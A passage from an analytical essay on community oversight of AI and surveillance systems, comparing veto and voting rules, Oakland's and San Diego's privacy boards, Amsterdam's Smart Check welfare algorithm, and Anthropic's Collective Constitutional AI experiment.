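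A stronger body can require managers to reply in writing by a set date, saying what they will do and why. Journalists, councillors and judges can then examine the reply. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026) includes a one-page charter template for city AI systems, with spaces for who has standing, what they can revise, how soon officials must answer complaints and how people can appeal.

Managers can still avoid the question members raise. If members write that the office should not use a chatbot for Somali speakers at all, managers might reply by promising a better glossary. Pandey and Saxena call this the "legibility trap", in which institutions record the comments that fit their procedures and lose those that would constrain them most, especially demands not to deploy a system. They studied 22 documents from three American cases chosen for their differences, so their work better explains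 how this happens than how common it is. They recommend that agencies publish demands for non-deployment and dissenting testimony. A steering body could also write the question itself and require a yes-or-no answer.

The body might instead have the power to set tests and pass marks. Suppose the office had planned to accept an error rate of up to 5 per cent. The chatbot would pass, because Somali speakers are such a small share of claimants that its average error rate is only 3.75 per cent. If the members applied the same limit to each language separately, the chatbot would fail. This power makes good use of limited time, since one decision covers every later version. But the rules must specify in advance what happens after a failure, or managers can publish the result and launch regardless. Testing the error rate would also miss the problem if a later version gave accurate advice but asked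 about immigration status so early that many people abandoned their claims.

A body with a veto could stop the launch over the immigration question. The effect would depend on what it can block. Stopping the whole service would deprive English speakers of a chatbot that works, while stopping only the Somali version could leave Somali speakers with a long wait for an interpreter. The members might therefore bargain with their veto and allow the English version on condition that the office hires more Somali-speaking staff.

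Claimants may lose money while the members deliberate. A deadline limits the delay, but the rules must also cover what happens if the members miss it. Counting silence as consent lets managers submit ten proposals at once and wait, while counting it as refusal lets a few members block everything by staying away. One compromise is to let minor updates through by default and require a vote on each new language or use. An emergency exception may also be necessary, but the deployer should not decide what counts as an emergency. *To be truly participative* observes that some decisions only seem urgent to the people implementing the technology. Pandey and Saxena report that Detroit's 2021 surveillance ordinance left the police to define the "exigent circumstances" in which they could avoid the usual approval process.

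### Counting the votes

If seven members want to launch the chatbot in both languages and the two Somali speakers do not, the result depends on the voting rule.

| Rule for approving a launch | Votes in favour required | Result at 7–2 | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 5 of 9 | Launch | Any five members |
| Three-quarters | 7 of 9 | Launch | Any three members |
| Four-fifths | 8 of 9 | No launch | Any two members |
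| Simple majority that includes both Somali speakers | 5 of 9 | No launch | Either Somali speaker, or any five members |

Under a simple majority, the two Somali speakers cannot change the result when the other seven members agree, but they have more influence when the others are divided. If each of the seven were equally likely to vote either way, the two would decide the result 55 per cent of the time by voting together. If each of the seven had a 90 per cent chance of supporting the launch, the figure would fall below 3 per cent. A fault that affects only one group is likely to leave most other members satisfied, so a minority has the least influence over launches that would harm only its own group.

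Raising the threshold from three-quarters to four-fifths lets the two Somali speakers block a launch, but it also lets any of the other 35 possible pairs among the nine members do so, and some may have much weaker reasons to object. A block reserved for the group most harmed is more precise, but in the table's version one Somali speaker can overrule the other eight members. Adding a third reserved seat and requiring two of the three to agree would avoid this. The city would also have to decide which group is most harmed. It could use test results, for example by giving a block to any language group whose error rate is more than twice the average. Quadratic voting, in which each extra vote uses more credits than the last, would let the two Somali speakers register how strongly they feel without giving them an automatic block.

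A high voting threshold for stopping a system makes it harder for a minority of members to do so. In Sahoo and colleagues' sample charter, a veto takes five of eight votes, and community representatives hold two seats. They would have to persuade three of the other six members, who are researchers, ethics or policy experts, and a lawyer. Those six could also pass a veto without the community representatives. This falls well short of the paper's aim that affected populations should "directly hold veto authority".

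Some international organisations already let groups of members block decisions. The Global Fund's *Constituencies* page lists ten voting seats for donors and ten for "implementers", who include governments, charities and communities that carry out or receive the work. Appointing the Global Fund's executive director requires a two-thirds majority in each group, so four members of either group can reject a candidate.

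Giving a broad group the power to block decisions may not protect a smaller group within it. In July 2021, the Global Fund's board approved a framework for the fund's next strategy even though both African seats voted against it, as their representatives recount in Aidspan's *Why the African Constituencies Voted No for the Global Fund Strategy Framework* (2021). Even if the two-thirds rule applied to that vote, the other eight implementers' votes would have been enough to meet it. The African constituencies complained that their two seats represented 46 countries and that Africa received more than 70 per cent of the fund's money. They asked for at least one more seat, but three votes out of 11 would still have been too few to block a decision.

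A group's power to block decisions can also disappear when officials draft the detailed rules. The founding document of GCERF, a fund for community work against violent extremism, suggested that when the board could not reach consensus, a decision should need a majority in each of two groups. One group would be donors, businesses and foundations, and the other would be recipient countries and non-governmental organisations. In GCERF's *DOC.04 Governance Documents Part 1* (2015), its secretariat instead proposed a simple majority of all voting members present, at least initially, "for the sake of simplicity".

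### The case for a veto

Sahoo and colleagues argue that ethics reviews fail because nobody involved has both the authority and the duty to say no. Researchers, universities, funders and buyers can each blame someone else. A university that turns down military money loses out to less scrupulous competitors, and an ethics report can make people feel they have acted responsibly even if it changes no decision. A veto would give one committee the authority to refuse. If every institution adopted it, competitors could no longer profit by ignoring the risks. The argument about blame also applies to the benefits chatbot, because the office and the developer can each hold the other responsible for the Somali errors.

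The paper's closest precedent is the ethics committee, or institutional review board, which must approve research on human subjects before it starts at American institutions that receive federal money. An institution that ignores its board risks losing its funding. Sahoo and colleagues credit these boards with preventing abuses like the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis. But they admit that the boards vary in quality, may defer to their own institutions and have no say over how others use the findings. Their other examples are export controls and nuclear inspections, though the nuclear inspectorate cannot impose sanctions itself and has to refer violations to the UN Security Council. These precedents show that an outside check can restrain powerful organisations, but none gives a controlling vote to the people most at risk.

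A toy model in the appendix defines enforceability as ρ = αⁿ⁻¹/n, where n is the number of actors in the chain of responsibility and α is the probability that each additional actor coordinates. With the default values of six actors and a probability of 0.95, enforceability is 0.95⁵/6, or about 13 per cent. Most of the reduction comes from dividing by six, since even perfect coordination would give only 17 per cent. When a veto exists, the model sets enforceability to 100 per cent by definition.

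It treats restraint similarly. Without a veto, each institution weighs the advantages of military work against the prestige and costs of restraint. The default values give an equilibrium restraint level of 0.3/(2 × 0.6 + 0.8), or 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a veto, restraint equals the level the user enters.

The model calculates the share of harm prevented as D × ρ × r, where D is the level of documentation and r is restraint. With full documentation and no veto, the share is about 2 per cent. If the user adds a veto and enters 0.8 for restraint, it rises to 80 per cent, because D and ρ are both 1. Documentation is zero by default, so the share stays at zero if the user changes only the veto settings.

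The model therefore cannot show that vetoes work, because it assumes that they do. It also omits the harm a committee causes by blocking something useful. Its premise that a veto is worthless without documentation is reasonable. A fairer version would allow for a veto that fails. If the members had to obtain the documents, notice the problem, win the vote and make the managers comply, and each step succeeded 80 per cent of the time, the veto would take effect in 41 per cent of cases. This is still well above 13 per cent, although these inputs are as invented as the original ones.

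### Collective consent assemblies

Kyi and colleagues propose collective consent assemblies, temporary groups of randomly selected people who would decide on behalf of everyone whether companies may use personal data for a particular purpose. They designed the assemblies partly to replace website consent notices, which most people click through without reading. A regulator or company would start the process. The members would hear from companies and independent experts, discuss the request, and accept it, accept it with conditions or refuse it. The assembly would pass on only recommendations with at least 75 per cent support. Regulators and companies would have to explain any departure from these recommendations, so the assembly's power would be closer to requiring a written reply than to a veto.

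In one of their invented examples, a start-up wants to train an image generator on photographs that people have uploaded to other websites. The assembly includes people who never uploaded anything, because they may appear in someone else's pictures. It rejects the plan on the grounds that users could not have foreseen this use when they agreed to the websites' terms.

Convening a new assembly for each decision gives companies less time to win over the members, and no one has to serve for years. A large assembly can also reflect the population better than nine people can. But the organisers gain influence by choosing the questions and experts, and the assembly disbands before the next version of the system is released. A steering body could notice that the benefits chatbot had become worse in Somali and call a vote, while an assembly would have to wait for a regulator or company to convene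 it.

A company could also respond to each refusal by revising its proposal and taking it to another assembly with different members. If each assembly had a 20 per cent chance of accepting, a company that tried five times would have a 67 per cent chance of at least one acceptance. A waiting period, or a rule that the new proposal must address the previous objections, would make repeated attempts harder.

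The 75 per cent threshold may be easier to reach than it sounds. Kyi and colleagues cite research on similar assemblies in which 90 per cent of proposed policies had agreement rates above 70 per cent. But a small minority can still be outvoted. An assembly of 100 claimants that mirrored the benefits office's users would include about five Somali speakers, and the other 95 could approve the chatbot without them.

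Kyi and colleagues would hold separate assemblies for groups with particular vulnerabilities, and would also let individuals opt out of collective decisions. Separate decisions are practical for the benefits office, which can switch off the Somali version and leave the English one running. They are much harder to apply to the image generator, where the general assembly could accept the same model that a separate assembly of women refuses. Kyi and colleagues do not say which decision should prevail. They present the idea as theoretical, and nobody has yet tested it. They acknowledge that it could be slow and vulnerable to manipulation by companies, and that it could limit individual choice.

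A city could use both designs. An assembly of 100 claimants might set the maximum error rate for any language every few years, since that choice affects everyone and needs broad support. The nine-member steering body could then check each new version of the chatbot against that limit, and speakers of any language in which it fails could separately block that version.

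## What happened where community bodies had power, and where they did not

Residents of Oakland, California, have reviewed their city's surveillance technology through a standing commission since 2016. The commission grew out of protests against a surveillance hub the city was planning in 2013, which would have combined licence-plate readers, gunshot detectors, facial recognition and more than 700 cameras, some of them in schools and public housing. After the protests, the council restricted the hub to the port and airport, and in January 2016 it created the nine-member Privacy Advisory Commission. No other American city had given a civilian board such broad powers, according to The Oaklandside's *Lauded as a national model* (2021).

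### Oakland's ordinance and what came of it

Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission spent 18 months developing a surveillance ordinance, which the city council adopted unanimously in May 2018 (City of Oakland, *PAC Surveillance Technology Ordinance Approved by City Council*, 2018). Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) sets out the amended procedure. A department that wants a new tool must tell the commission's chair before it looks for money or suppliers. It then writes a report on the tool's likely effects, costs and alternatives, and a policy on who may use the tool and for what. The commission recommends that the council adopt, change or reject the policy. If the commission takes longer than 90 days, the department can go to the council without a recommendation.

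The council may approve the tool only after it has considered the commission's advice and found that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the proposal will safeguard civil liberties, and that no cheaper or less intrusive alternative would work as well. Each year the department reports on how it used the tool, and the council decides whether the benefits still outweigh the costs. If not, it can order changes to the policy or withdraw its approval, in which case the department must stop using the tool. Throughout, the commission can only advise, and the council holds the veto.

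The commission's seats correspond to the seven council districts, the at-large councilmember and the mayor. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2025) lists two of the nine seats as vacant in September 2025. In 2021 most members had worked on privacy or technology, including a manager at Facebook and a former chief technology officer of San Francisco. Their expertise helped them question the police, but it didn't necessarily mean they spoke for the residents whom the police stop most often. The chair, Brian Hofer, did have some experience of being stopped, though. In 2019 sheriff's deputies from a neighbouring county drew their guns on him and his brother after a camera wrongly identified their rental car as stolen.

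The table shows how the council and police responded in four disputes.

| Matter | What the commission did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Devices that imitate a phone tower to locate phones, which police had used since 2006 | Drafted a policy requiring warrants and yearly reports | The council adopted it |
| A little-known agreement with the federal immigration agency, ICE | Uncovered it while investigating a 2017 raid | The council ended the agreement |
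| Licence-plate readers on police cars, 2021 | Recommended a two-year suspension | A council committee told the police to hand over missing records instead |
| A contract for a network of fixed plate readers, 2025 | Voted 4–2 against | The council approved it 7–1 |

The commission succeeded when it revealed something little known, and when the remedy let the police continue most of their work. It failed when it asked them to give up a tool they used every day and credited with solving murders. Four disputes are too few to establish a rule, but this pattern is what one would expect of a body that has to persuade elected politicians.

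The 2021 dispute also showed how much the commission depended on the police for information. Hofer had been asking since 2019 for records of how the police used the plate readers. They told him to file a public records request, even though he chaired the commission, and never supplied everything he asked for. The reports they eventually produced revealed that they had given the FBI more access than their own policy allowed. The police also admitted that they had kept data for two years when the policy allowed six months, and that they had done no audits for 2016, 2017 or 2018. Hofer sued the city in September 2021 under a provision of the ordinance that lets anyone go to court over a violation.

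According to The Oaklandside, Oakland's chief privacy officer thought the departments had misunderstood their duties and were not trying to obstruct anyone. Even if he was right, the departments' goodwill would not have been enough, because the commission had no staff to find out what was missing. Seattle had three full-time employees working on its surveillance ordinance. Hofer concluded that the model could not work without an inspector general with the authority to examine a department's data directly.

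The 2025 contract was with Flock Safety, an Atlanta company whose cameras record passing licence plates. After the commission voted against it in October, a council committee split 2–2 in November, Piedmont Exedra reports. Two commissioners resigned around that time, and one then sued the police department, according to Briefly's *Oakland rejects $2 million contract with surveillance company*. In December the full council approved the contract with one vote against.

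Nearly a year later, nobody had signed Oakland's contract with Flock. Urbach's *Flock cameras roll even though Oakland has yet to sign contract* reports that the cameras were running anyway, and that neither the city nor the company would say why. A local journalist interviewed in Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026) guessed that the city was relying on an older agreement with the state highway patrol. The police had told the council that they needed the contract's additional cameras to keep reducing crime, but those additional cameras never arrived. Conditions that a steering body negotiates into a contract may likewise have no force until the contract is signed.

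The police still had to report after the commission's defeat. Residents learned from the police department's report for 2025 that the cameras had recorded about 638 million plates in a year and that dozens of other agencies could look at the results. But these reports can be slow to arrive. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Privacy Advisory Commission Meeting Agenda Packet* (2025) shows that a police report about a crime database, covering 2024, was on the agenda as late as November 2025.

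### Four conditions for a binding say

Pandey and Saxena found their legibility trap in Oakland, in Allegheny County's child-welfare tool and in Detroit's use of facial recognition. Allegheny's documents recorded concerns about data security but left out the objection, which other researchers had heard from affected families, that the tool treats poverty as a sign of child maltreatment. Ethics reviewers commissioned for the county found it hard to imagine an ethical case against using the most accurate predictor. Their reasoning assumes the county should be making such predictions, which was the point in dispute.

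Community meetings did little to restrain the Allegheny tool, but the staff who used it did restrain it. In an independent study that Pandey and Saxena cite, the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent disparity between Black and white children in the share of cases the county chose to investigate. Workers cut this to 9 per cent by considering each family's circumstances and allowing for the tool's weaknesses. A community that cannot win a veto might therefore benefit from pressing for staff to have the right to override a system.

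In 2017 the Detroit police signed a contract for facial recognition without public input or the city council's approval. A coalition of civil rights groups opposed the technology at several council hearings. In September 2020 Tawana Petty told the council that Detroit was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while predominantly white cities were banning it. The council extended the contract, and one councilmember explained his vote by saying that victims of crime wanted every available tool. The following year the council passed an ordinance requiring a public hearing and a council vote before the police could deploy new surveillance technology, but it included an exception for emergencies, which Petty criticised.

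Pandey and Saxena argue that the council treated Petty's criticism of racial surveillance as one more preference to be outweighed. A defender of the council could reply that elected politicians are supposed to weigh one group's objections against the needs of crime victims, and that losing a vote differs from being ignored. That reply is less convincing because the council had not voted before the police signed the original contract.

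Oakland did better, on their account, because it met four conditions:

- The ordinance provided for a binding refusal before any particular dispute arose.
- The body reviewing the technology was legally independent of the police.
- The police had to justify the technology, so that residents did not have to prove it harmful.
- The police had to account for their use of it every year.

Pandey and Saxena compare the wording of two documents. Allegheny's described community engagement as something the county had done, while Oakland's ordinance required the council to consider the commission's review before it could act. They call this only a "partial escape" because the police still withheld records, and the dispute moved from whether the institution would acknowledge opposition to whether it would obey the law.

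The four conditions are sensible, but the evidence for them is thin because the comparison is mainly between Oakland, which had all four, and places that had few or none. It cannot show whether Oakland needed all four, or whether yearly reports alone would have achieved most of the benefit. The power of binding refusal also belonged to the council, so the community could not stop anything when the council disagreed with the commission, as it did in 2025.

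Campaigning in Oakland may also explain both the law and its results. Campaigners had forced the council to shrink the surveillance hub before the commission existed, and might have won some later disputes without it. Pandey and Saxena acknowledge that political organising produced the four conditions, but they believe other places could reproduce those conditions without Oakland's history, partly by adapting model laws that civil liberties groups circulate.

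### San Diego: a similar law and a weaker board

San Diego's similar ordinance, passed in 2022, allows a rough test of that belief. The city had agreed in 2016 to spend $30 million on streetlights with cameras and sensors but abandoned them after public opposition, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a newspaper history reposted by the local community group PANA. The new law required departments to take each surveillance tool to a Privacy Advisory Board and then to the council, which would review its approval every year. Gizmodo's *San Diego Citizens Wrest Control of Surveillance Tech* reports that the police won two amendments before the ordinance passed, one of which exempted city employees working on behalf of federal agencies such as the FBI.

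The board soon had more work than it could do. The city used over 300 tools and had one year to get them all approved, but by July 2023 none had completed the process. The council then gave itself three more years (Wray, 2023, *San Diego extends deadline for surveillance technology review by three years*). According to StateScoop, the board's chair calculated that members could meet the new deadline by reviewing seven or eight tools a month. By early 2024 they had finished reviewing only one, a police network of cameras and plate readers, after eight months. City officials blamed the wording of the law. Some advocates blamed the city, which had neither produced a full list of its technologies nor filled a long-vacant seat on the board (The San Diego Union-Tribune, 2024).

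In January 2024 San Diego's council voted 6–2 for changes the mayor had proposed, including new exemptions. The vice chair of the city's surveillance oversight board told Courthouse News that the changes had "stripped significant amount of oversight from the community". That summer the board had too few members to meet legally. Advocates quoted in KPBS's *San Diego's surveillance watchdog hobbled as mayor leaves vacancies unfilled* (2024) held the mayor responsible. If they were right, he had disabled the board overseeing his own administration without having to repeal anything or defend the decision in a vote. A steering body's charter could guard against this by letting someone other than the usual appointer fill a seat that stays empty for, say, 60 days.

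The board was meeting again by 2026, but nobody had told it about a new police contract for another Flock product. Its members learned of the contract from Axios' *San Diego privacy board seeks more police tech oversight* (2026) and earlier Axios reporting. The chair asked for a formal role in deciding whether a new tool counts as surveillance under the ordinance. The request matters because a department that classifies its own tools can decide which of them the board sees. Similarly, a developer that could decide for itself whether a model change was a minor update could choose which changes an oversight body sees.

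At the yearly review required by the ordinance, on 16 November 2026, the council voted unanimously to withdraw the police department's permission to use Flock's plate readers, and 5–2 to withdraw permission for the cameras in its current streetlights. It renewed permission for dozens of other tools. Five months earlier, a majority had voted to keep the Flock contract, according to KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026).

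San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board had not asked for this outcome in its main recommendations the year before, so it is not clearly a victory for community oversight. In April 2025 the board advised the council to approve the police department's annual report with modifications. Its November memo, *PAB Review and Recommendation of the San Diego Police Department's Revised ALPR* (2025), supported the plate-reader policy on condition that the police made specified changes.

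Councilmembers changed their minds for other reasons. The city had left its plate database open to federal and out-of-state agencies for months, which alarmed immigrants. The police chief called this "an honest miss" and said nobody had used the database for immigration cases. Three men claimed in two lawsuits that errors involving the cameras had led police to arrest or shoot the wrong person. Then a reporter revealed that investigators had used the cameras to track a police officer and a domestic violence victim he was suspected of having a relationship with. The police, who denied any misuse, had used plate data in at least six internal investigations, according to the reporter's KPBS article, *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights*.

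The ordinance helped turn this anger into a decision. It required permission to be reviewed each year, so a vote was already due in December, and the council president brought it forward. But other cities reached the same result without waiting for a yearly review. Santa Ana's council voted 6–0 the next day to end its contracts with Flock and another supplier, and Mountain View had ended its own in February, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Santa Ana suspends its Flock license plate reader camera system* (2026). Los Angeles police also declined to renew their Flock contracts, but then prepared to install hundreds of readers from a competitor. A community that objects to a kind of system needs to word its objection to cover other suppliers too.

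San Diego's police credit the city's 500 cameras with helping to solve 941 cases and make 706 arrests since 2023. These figures do not show how many of those cases officers would have solved without the cameras, but some of the benefit is probably real, and residents will lose it. The cameras stayed in place after the vote because the city still had to agree with Flock on their removal.

In both Oakland and San Diego, the result depended on a majority of elected politicians, and the stronger board did not produce stronger restraint. Oakland's commission was more established and opposed the Flock contract outright, but the city's cameras were still running in November 2026. San Diego's board had been unable to meet for part of its short life and had recommended conditional approval, yet the council withdrew permission.

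### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam's city government built its own algorithm, Smart Check, so the city's decisions were closer to those of an AI developer. Smart Check was meant to pick out welfare applications that needed further investigation. It used municipal records of things such as income, assets, family composition and earlier claims, as Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes. The city hoped it would be fairer than existing practice.

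The city consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body on work and income whose members included benefit recipients. The council objected to the algorithm, but the city piloted it anyway. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, the pilot ran from April to July 2023. The model was trained on past cases and used 15 data points to label each application as worth investigating or not. A staff member then checked the label.

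The developers had adjusted an earlier version of the system because it wrongly flagged immigrants too often, but in the live pilot the adjusted version wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals too often. The alderman responsible decided to stop the project. City councillors held a technical session on the evaluation and on how to measure bias, and on 17 April 2024 they agreed with his decision, according to the project history on Openresearch.amsterdam. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) presents a journalistic investigation of the project.

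The project history says citizen participation played a "crucial role" in development, and Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *Slimme Check* (2024) calls the Participation Council's input on design and use "valuable". Both descriptions may be accurate, since an advisory body can improve a system's details and still lose the argument over whether to use it. But someone who read only these descriptions might think the process had worked as its participants wished.

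With a veto, the Participation Council could have spared the applicants in the pilot from being sorted by a biased model. But the city would have learned less, because some of the bias appeared only in live use. A refusal also would not have made the old system fair, since staff who choose whom to investigate have their own biases. There is a reasonable case for letting such a body refuse a full launch while allowing a small trial, provided the result that would end the trial is agreed in advance. The trial would still need to protect the people in it, for example through an independent check before any investigation begins.

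A right of appeal is unlikely to satisfy people who object to the system itself. The Max Planck Society describes research in which benefit recipients rejected the use of AI in welfare decisions, and the prospect of a right to appeal raised their trust only slightly. That right was hypothetical, so a real one that quickly corrected mistakes might raise trust more.

### Advisory boards in HIV trials

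Medical research has a longer history of giving communities a formal role without a veto. In the late 1980s, American AIDS activists demanded a say in planning drug trials, and community advisory boards later became normal in publicly funded HIV research. The boards, which usually include people living with HIV or at risk of it, comment on study plans, consent forms and recruitment. The researchers decide what to change, and a separate ethics committee decides whether the study may proceed.

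Much of the evidence that these boards change protocols comes from researchers and board members describing their own work. Their accounts report clearer consent forms and better recruitment more often than changes to a trial's central question or design. It is also unclear from them what the researchers would have done without a board. An advisory board can have real influence when researchers need its help to recruit and keep participants, because a trial without enough participants will fail. Benefit claimants have much less leverage over a city, since few of them can do without their benefits.

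The biggest changes have come from outside the boards. In 2004 Cambodian sex workers objected to a planned trial of tenofovir, a drug that researchers hoped would prevent HIV infection. They wanted long-term medical cover for any side effects, and the Cambodian government cancelled the trial before it started. The sex workers succeeded by making the dispute public and finding someone with the authority to act on it, much as San Diego's campaigners did. The cancellation also delayed evidence about a drug that later proved effective at preventing infection.

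### What the comparisons can show

Any difference in results between these cities may come from their campaigners rather than the strength of their boards, because places with active campaigners are more likely to create a board, attract journalists and elect politicians who listen. A better test would compare many cities before and after they adopted an ordinance with similar cities that did not. Pandey and Saxena count 25 American jurisdictions that had passed a version of such an ordinance by 2021, which might be enough to begin that comparison.

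It is hard to decide what counts as success for a community board. Counting refusals would make a board look useless if departments had learned to bring it only good proposals. Police in Oakland, for example, may have dropped some ideas because they expected the city's commission to object, and its minutes would not record those ideas. A board that forced many small changes could look effective even if every system it reviewed went ahead. Bitter disputes also attract more coverage than routine reviews, so the published record probably makes relations between boards and departments look worse than they usually are.

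The cases are better evidence of how oversight can fail. Oakland's police could withhold records for years, San Diego's board could lose its quorum, and Amsterdam could treat an objection as one piece of advice among many. One example is enough to show that a failure is possible, and anyone drafting the rules for a steering body can plan for it.

For AI alignment, this evidence is most relevant to a steering body's power over deployment. A city buying plate readers is in much the same position as a hospital or benefits office buying a chatbot, because each deploys a product that it can refuse or accept with conditions. Most of the disputes in Oakland and San Diego were about how the city used the readers: who could search the data, how long the police could keep it and whether they were obeying their own policy.

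An AI developer's choices are harder to bring before a board than a city's contract. A council can vote on a contract as a single document on a set date, while a model's behaviour results from many decisions about examples, raters, rules and weights, some of which change every week. A city can write down what a camera may record, but nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose model might say. Amsterdam's Smart Check is a closer comparison, since the city chose the model's data and tried to correct its biases, but it had one narrow task and a known group of applicants.

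In Oakland, an elected council also had authority over both the commission and the police. When the two disagreed, the council could hear each side and give a binding order. A private developer has no such body above it unless a law or contract provides one. A company that copied only Oakland's commission would fill the roles of both the police and the council, because it would receive the community's advice, decide whether to follow it and then report on its own compliance.

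## How a community's decision becomes a change in a model

A decision about a language model is harder to carry out than a city's decision to take down a camera, because no single line of code produces the behaviour that people want to change. Suppose claimants at the benefits office decide that its chatbot should not ask about immigration status until the answer affects the claim. The office could add this rule to the written instructions that the model receives before each conversation, which takes little time or money. But models do not always follow such instructions, especially when they conflict with the model's training, which the office does not control.

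A developer that wants to train the model on the claimants' decision must collect people's judgements, combine them, word the result as a rule, run the training and test whether the model behaves differently. Each step involves choices, and when AI companies have tried this, their own researchers have made most of those choices.

### Collective Constitutional AI: from 1,127 statements to 75 principles

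In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, ran an experiment that went through all of these steps. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes it in enough detail to show who made each choice. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but its tools could not match by race. The researchers accepted only people who had read about generative AI or talked about it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The filter probably improved the answers, but it also excluded people who know little about AI, even though they may have to deal with it at a benefits office.

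Participants used Polis, a website where people vote to agree, disagree or pass on one another's short statements. They could not discuss the statements. The researchers started with 21 example statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Each participant had to vote 30 times before adding a statement. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The researchers kept only 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they thought a constitution could not teach. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because the model had no means of reporting anything. This was a sensible reason in 2023, but it meant that the public could not settle a contested privacy question by voting. Developers of newer systems that can send emails can no longer avoid that question.

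The researchers then had to decide how much agreement was enough. Polis put people with similar voting records together, which produced two groups. For each statement, the researchers estimated the share of each group that would agree and multiplied the two shares to get a score called group-aware consensus. If 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other agreed, the score would be 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement with that score would have narrowly failed.

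The researchers set that cut-off to match the length of Anthropic's constitution, not from a theory of how much consent a rule needs. Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they worked down the list of public statements until they also had 95. They wanted the two constitutions to be comparable, and they thought training was more likely to succeed if the lengths were similar. At least half of the 275 statements fell below the cut-off, and more would have passed if Anthropic's constitution had been longer.

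Next, three researchers merged overlapping statements so that an idea would not gain weight just because several people had submitted it. They reworded each result as an instruction for choosing between two answers, which the training method required. The rewording could change a statement's meaning. One participant wrote "Never sexually harass". The equivalent principle in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) favours the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users". This replaces the participant's prohibition with a ranking of two answers, both of which could be unacceptable.

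The finished constitution had 75 principles to Anthropic's 58, and about half of the ideas overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. It also more often described what the model should do, whereas Anthropic's tended to describe what it should avoid. Some of the public's principles give little guidance, such as the one that favours the response with "the most good qualities". Others conflict, such as one that asks for answers "without filter" and another that prefers whatever is "least scary". The researchers did not rank the principles, so these conflicts had to be resolved in training without public guidance.

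Some of Anthropic's principles have no equivalent in the public's version. Three are about not appearing to give expert medical, legal or financial advice, and four are about not offending people from non-Western or less industrialised societies. The participants may not have opposed these ideas, but they were all Americans, and nobody from those societies could propose or vote for a principle.

### How the voting rule can overrule a group

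Multiplying the shares protects a minority better than averaging them. Suppose the benefits office asks three equal-sized groups of claimants whether they would accept each of two rules about immigration status.

| Rule | English speakers | Polish speakers | Somali speakers | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask at the start | 95% | 95% | 30% | 73% | 0.27 |
| Ask only when it affects the claim | 70% | 70% | 75% | 72% | 0.37 |

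If the office went by the average, it would ask at the start, even though 70 per cent of Somali speakers do not accept that rule. The margin would be wider if the office counted all claimants equally and Somali speakers made up only 5 per cent of them, with 92 per cent approval for asking at the start and 70 per cent for the alternative.

If the office instead required 60 per cent approval in every group, asking at the start would fail and the other rule would pass. The other rule also has the higher product, but only if Somali speakers count as a group. Polis grouped people by their votes, and Huang and colleagues chose not to analyse the results by demographic group, partly to protect privacy. If the software put the Polish and Somali speakers together, their combined approval of asking at the start would be 62.5 per cent. The product for asking at the start would then rise to 0.59, compared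 with 0.51 for the other rule, so it would win even though most Somali speakers reject it.

A strict threshold can also return power to the organisation that set it. If each group had to reach 80 per cent, both rules would fail, and managers would decide when the chatbot asked its question. Similarly, when Anthropic's researchers dropped divisive statements, the model still had to respond to questions on those subjects, and its responses depended on the remaining principles and on training that the company controlled. A community that wants a say on disputed questions needs a procedure for rules that fail, such as a second round in which people discuss and amend them.

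### What the training changed

Anthropic used its existing method, Constitutional AI, to train one model on the public's constitution and another on its own, and kept everything else the same. In outline, the model being trained writes two answers to a prompt, and a language model picks the one that better fits a principle from the constitution. These choices replace human raters' judgements about harmlessness, but human raters still judge helpfulness.

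That made for a fair comparison, but some of the public's principles may have had little effect as a result. The prompts for this part of the training were designed to draw out harmful answers. A principle about clear writing or disability access would rarely affect the choice between two replies to a request for help with a crime. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that prompts suited to the public's principles might have worked better.

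The model trained on the public's constitution was about as capable as the one trained on Anthropic's. It scored 72.3 per cent on a broad test of knowledge and language, compared with 72.4 per cent for the other model, and 85.6 per cent on school mathematics, compared with 85.2 per cent. Raters found the two about equally helpful. On harmlessness, the model trained on Anthropic's constitution scored 22 Elo points higher, which means it would win about 53 of every 100 comparisons. That difference was barely statistically significant, and a table in the paper labels the same scores "harmfulness", which would reverse the result, so it is safest to treat the models as roughly equal.

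The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers asked the models questions that didn't include enough information to answer, and checked whether they relied on stereotypes. The model trained on the public's constitution was less biased in all nine categories, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. The principle about accessibility may explain this, but the researchers changed the whole constitution at once, so they could not tell which principles were responsible.

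Another test compared the models' answers with American opinion surveys. The model trained on the public's rules matched the opinions of every political group slightly less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion, in keeping with its principles on impartiality. People may reasonably want a chatbot that does not share their politics, so how closely a model's opinions match the public's is a poor measure of whether it follows the public's rules.

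None of these tests directly measured whether the model obeyed its constitution. In one suggestive example, the model trained on the public's constitution explained the scientific evidence when asked whether the moon landing was faked, while the other model declined to answer. But the researchers wrote some of their prompts specifically to bring out differences, so such examples do not show how often the models differed in ordinary use. A steering body could get better evidence by writing test conversations before training begins and keeping some secret from the developer. Members could then count, before and after training, how often the benefits chatbot asked about immigration status too early.

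According to Ovadya and colleagues, the model trained on the public's constitution was for research, and Anthropic used only one of the 75 public principles to train a model it deployed.

### OpenAI's surveys: from cases to rules

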